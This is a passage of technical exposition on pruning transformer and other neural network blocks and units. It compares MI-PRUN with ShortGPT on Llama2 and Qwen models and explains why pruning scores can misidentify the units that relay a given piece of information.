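A block that swaps every 0 and 1 preserves all the information, but deleting it could reverse the model's answers. Also, a trained block always gives the same output for the same input, so with exact activations every block would count as preserving the maximum information under this method. The ranking therefore depends on the limited precision of the estimate.

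The table compares average accuracy on ten language tests with ShortGPT's. ShortGPT also removes whole blocks, but chooses them by the cosine similarity between each block's input and output.

| Model | Parameters removed | Original | MI-PRUN | ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 15.3% | 65.91% | 63.15% | 51.67% |
| Llama2-13B | 24.4% | 70.62% | 62.74% | 57.11% |
| Qwen-7B | 13.1% | 74.51% | 65.36% | 65.13% |
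| Qwen-14B | 15.6% | 76.93% | 73.64% | 66.06% |

MI-PRUN had the higher average for all four models, but some of the difference may be luck. On WSC, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, Llama2-7B scored 63.46% after MI-PRUN and 36.54% after ShortGPT. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if one pruned model answered every question the same way and the other always gave the opposite answer. This test accounts for 2.7 of the 11.5 points between Llama2-7B's two averages.

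Other methods score whole layers in relation to the task. *Strategic Fusion Optimizes Transformer Compression* (2025) scores each layer by the information it shares with the labels, or by the new information it adds beyond the previous layer. Like MI-PRUN's scores, these can't distinguish between individual units within a layer.

### Why a good pruning score can miss the relays

Pruning succeeds if the smaller network stays accurate, often after retraining, whereas an analyst looking for relays wants to know which units carry a particular piece of information in the original network. A unit can therefore be unimportant for pruning but essential to the analysis.

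Suppose one image in 1,000 belongs to a particular class, and a single unit carries all the information about whether an image belongs to that class. Deleting the unit loses only 0.011 bit and need not lower accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage point, so pruning it would be right. But it is the most important unit in the layer for an analyst studying that class.

Copies lead to the opposite error. If the network gets A from Y_1 and does not use its copy Y_2, a pruning method can delete Y_1, keep Y_2 and retrain the next layer to use Y_2. The pruned network works as well as before, but Y_2 did not relay A in the original network.

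Pruning can change how a network works even when the network stays accurate. Ganesh and colleagues found that their pruned networks based decisions on smaller parts of the image and were easier to fool with deliberately altered images. The networks' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. Fan and colleagues replaced 60% of the units in their translation network with new ones and trained only the replacements. The BLEU score rose from 43.3 to 43.9, so the replacements worked better than the original units, even though the originals may well have carried information that the translations depended on.

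Removing a layer can also change the information in later layers. *TAPIOCA* (2026) reports that removing layers chosen for a particular task consistently increased the estimated information about the answer in the next layer. Measuring the intact network wouldn't reveal this gain, because removing a layer changes the next layer's input and therefore its activations. The paper nevertheless concludes that information bottlenecks don't explain why pruning sometimes improves accuracy.

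A test with less retraining stays closer to the original network. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* selected units without using labels, then readjusted only the output bias, which sets the threshold between two classes. On a task of telling 1s from 7s, the selected units preserved accuracy better than random sets of the same size when few units remained. Because the remaining weights stayed fixed, the network could not learn a new way to use those units.

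For a wide layer, an analyst can look for the relays of one class by refitting predictors instead of counting patterns. With 1,000 units in 50 groups, this means training one predictor on the whole layer, 50 with one group missing and 50 on one group alone. The single-group predictors help find units with copies in other groups, which leaving out one group at a time would miss. If five groups matter, training a predictor without each of their 100 units brings the total to 201. This method can still miss units that are informative only in combination with units from other groups, and it measures only the information that the chosen type of predictor can use.

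The same approach might work for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of a few active features from a large set. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* suggests scoring these features separately for relevance to the task and for how easily other features could replace them, but presents this as an untested hypothesis.
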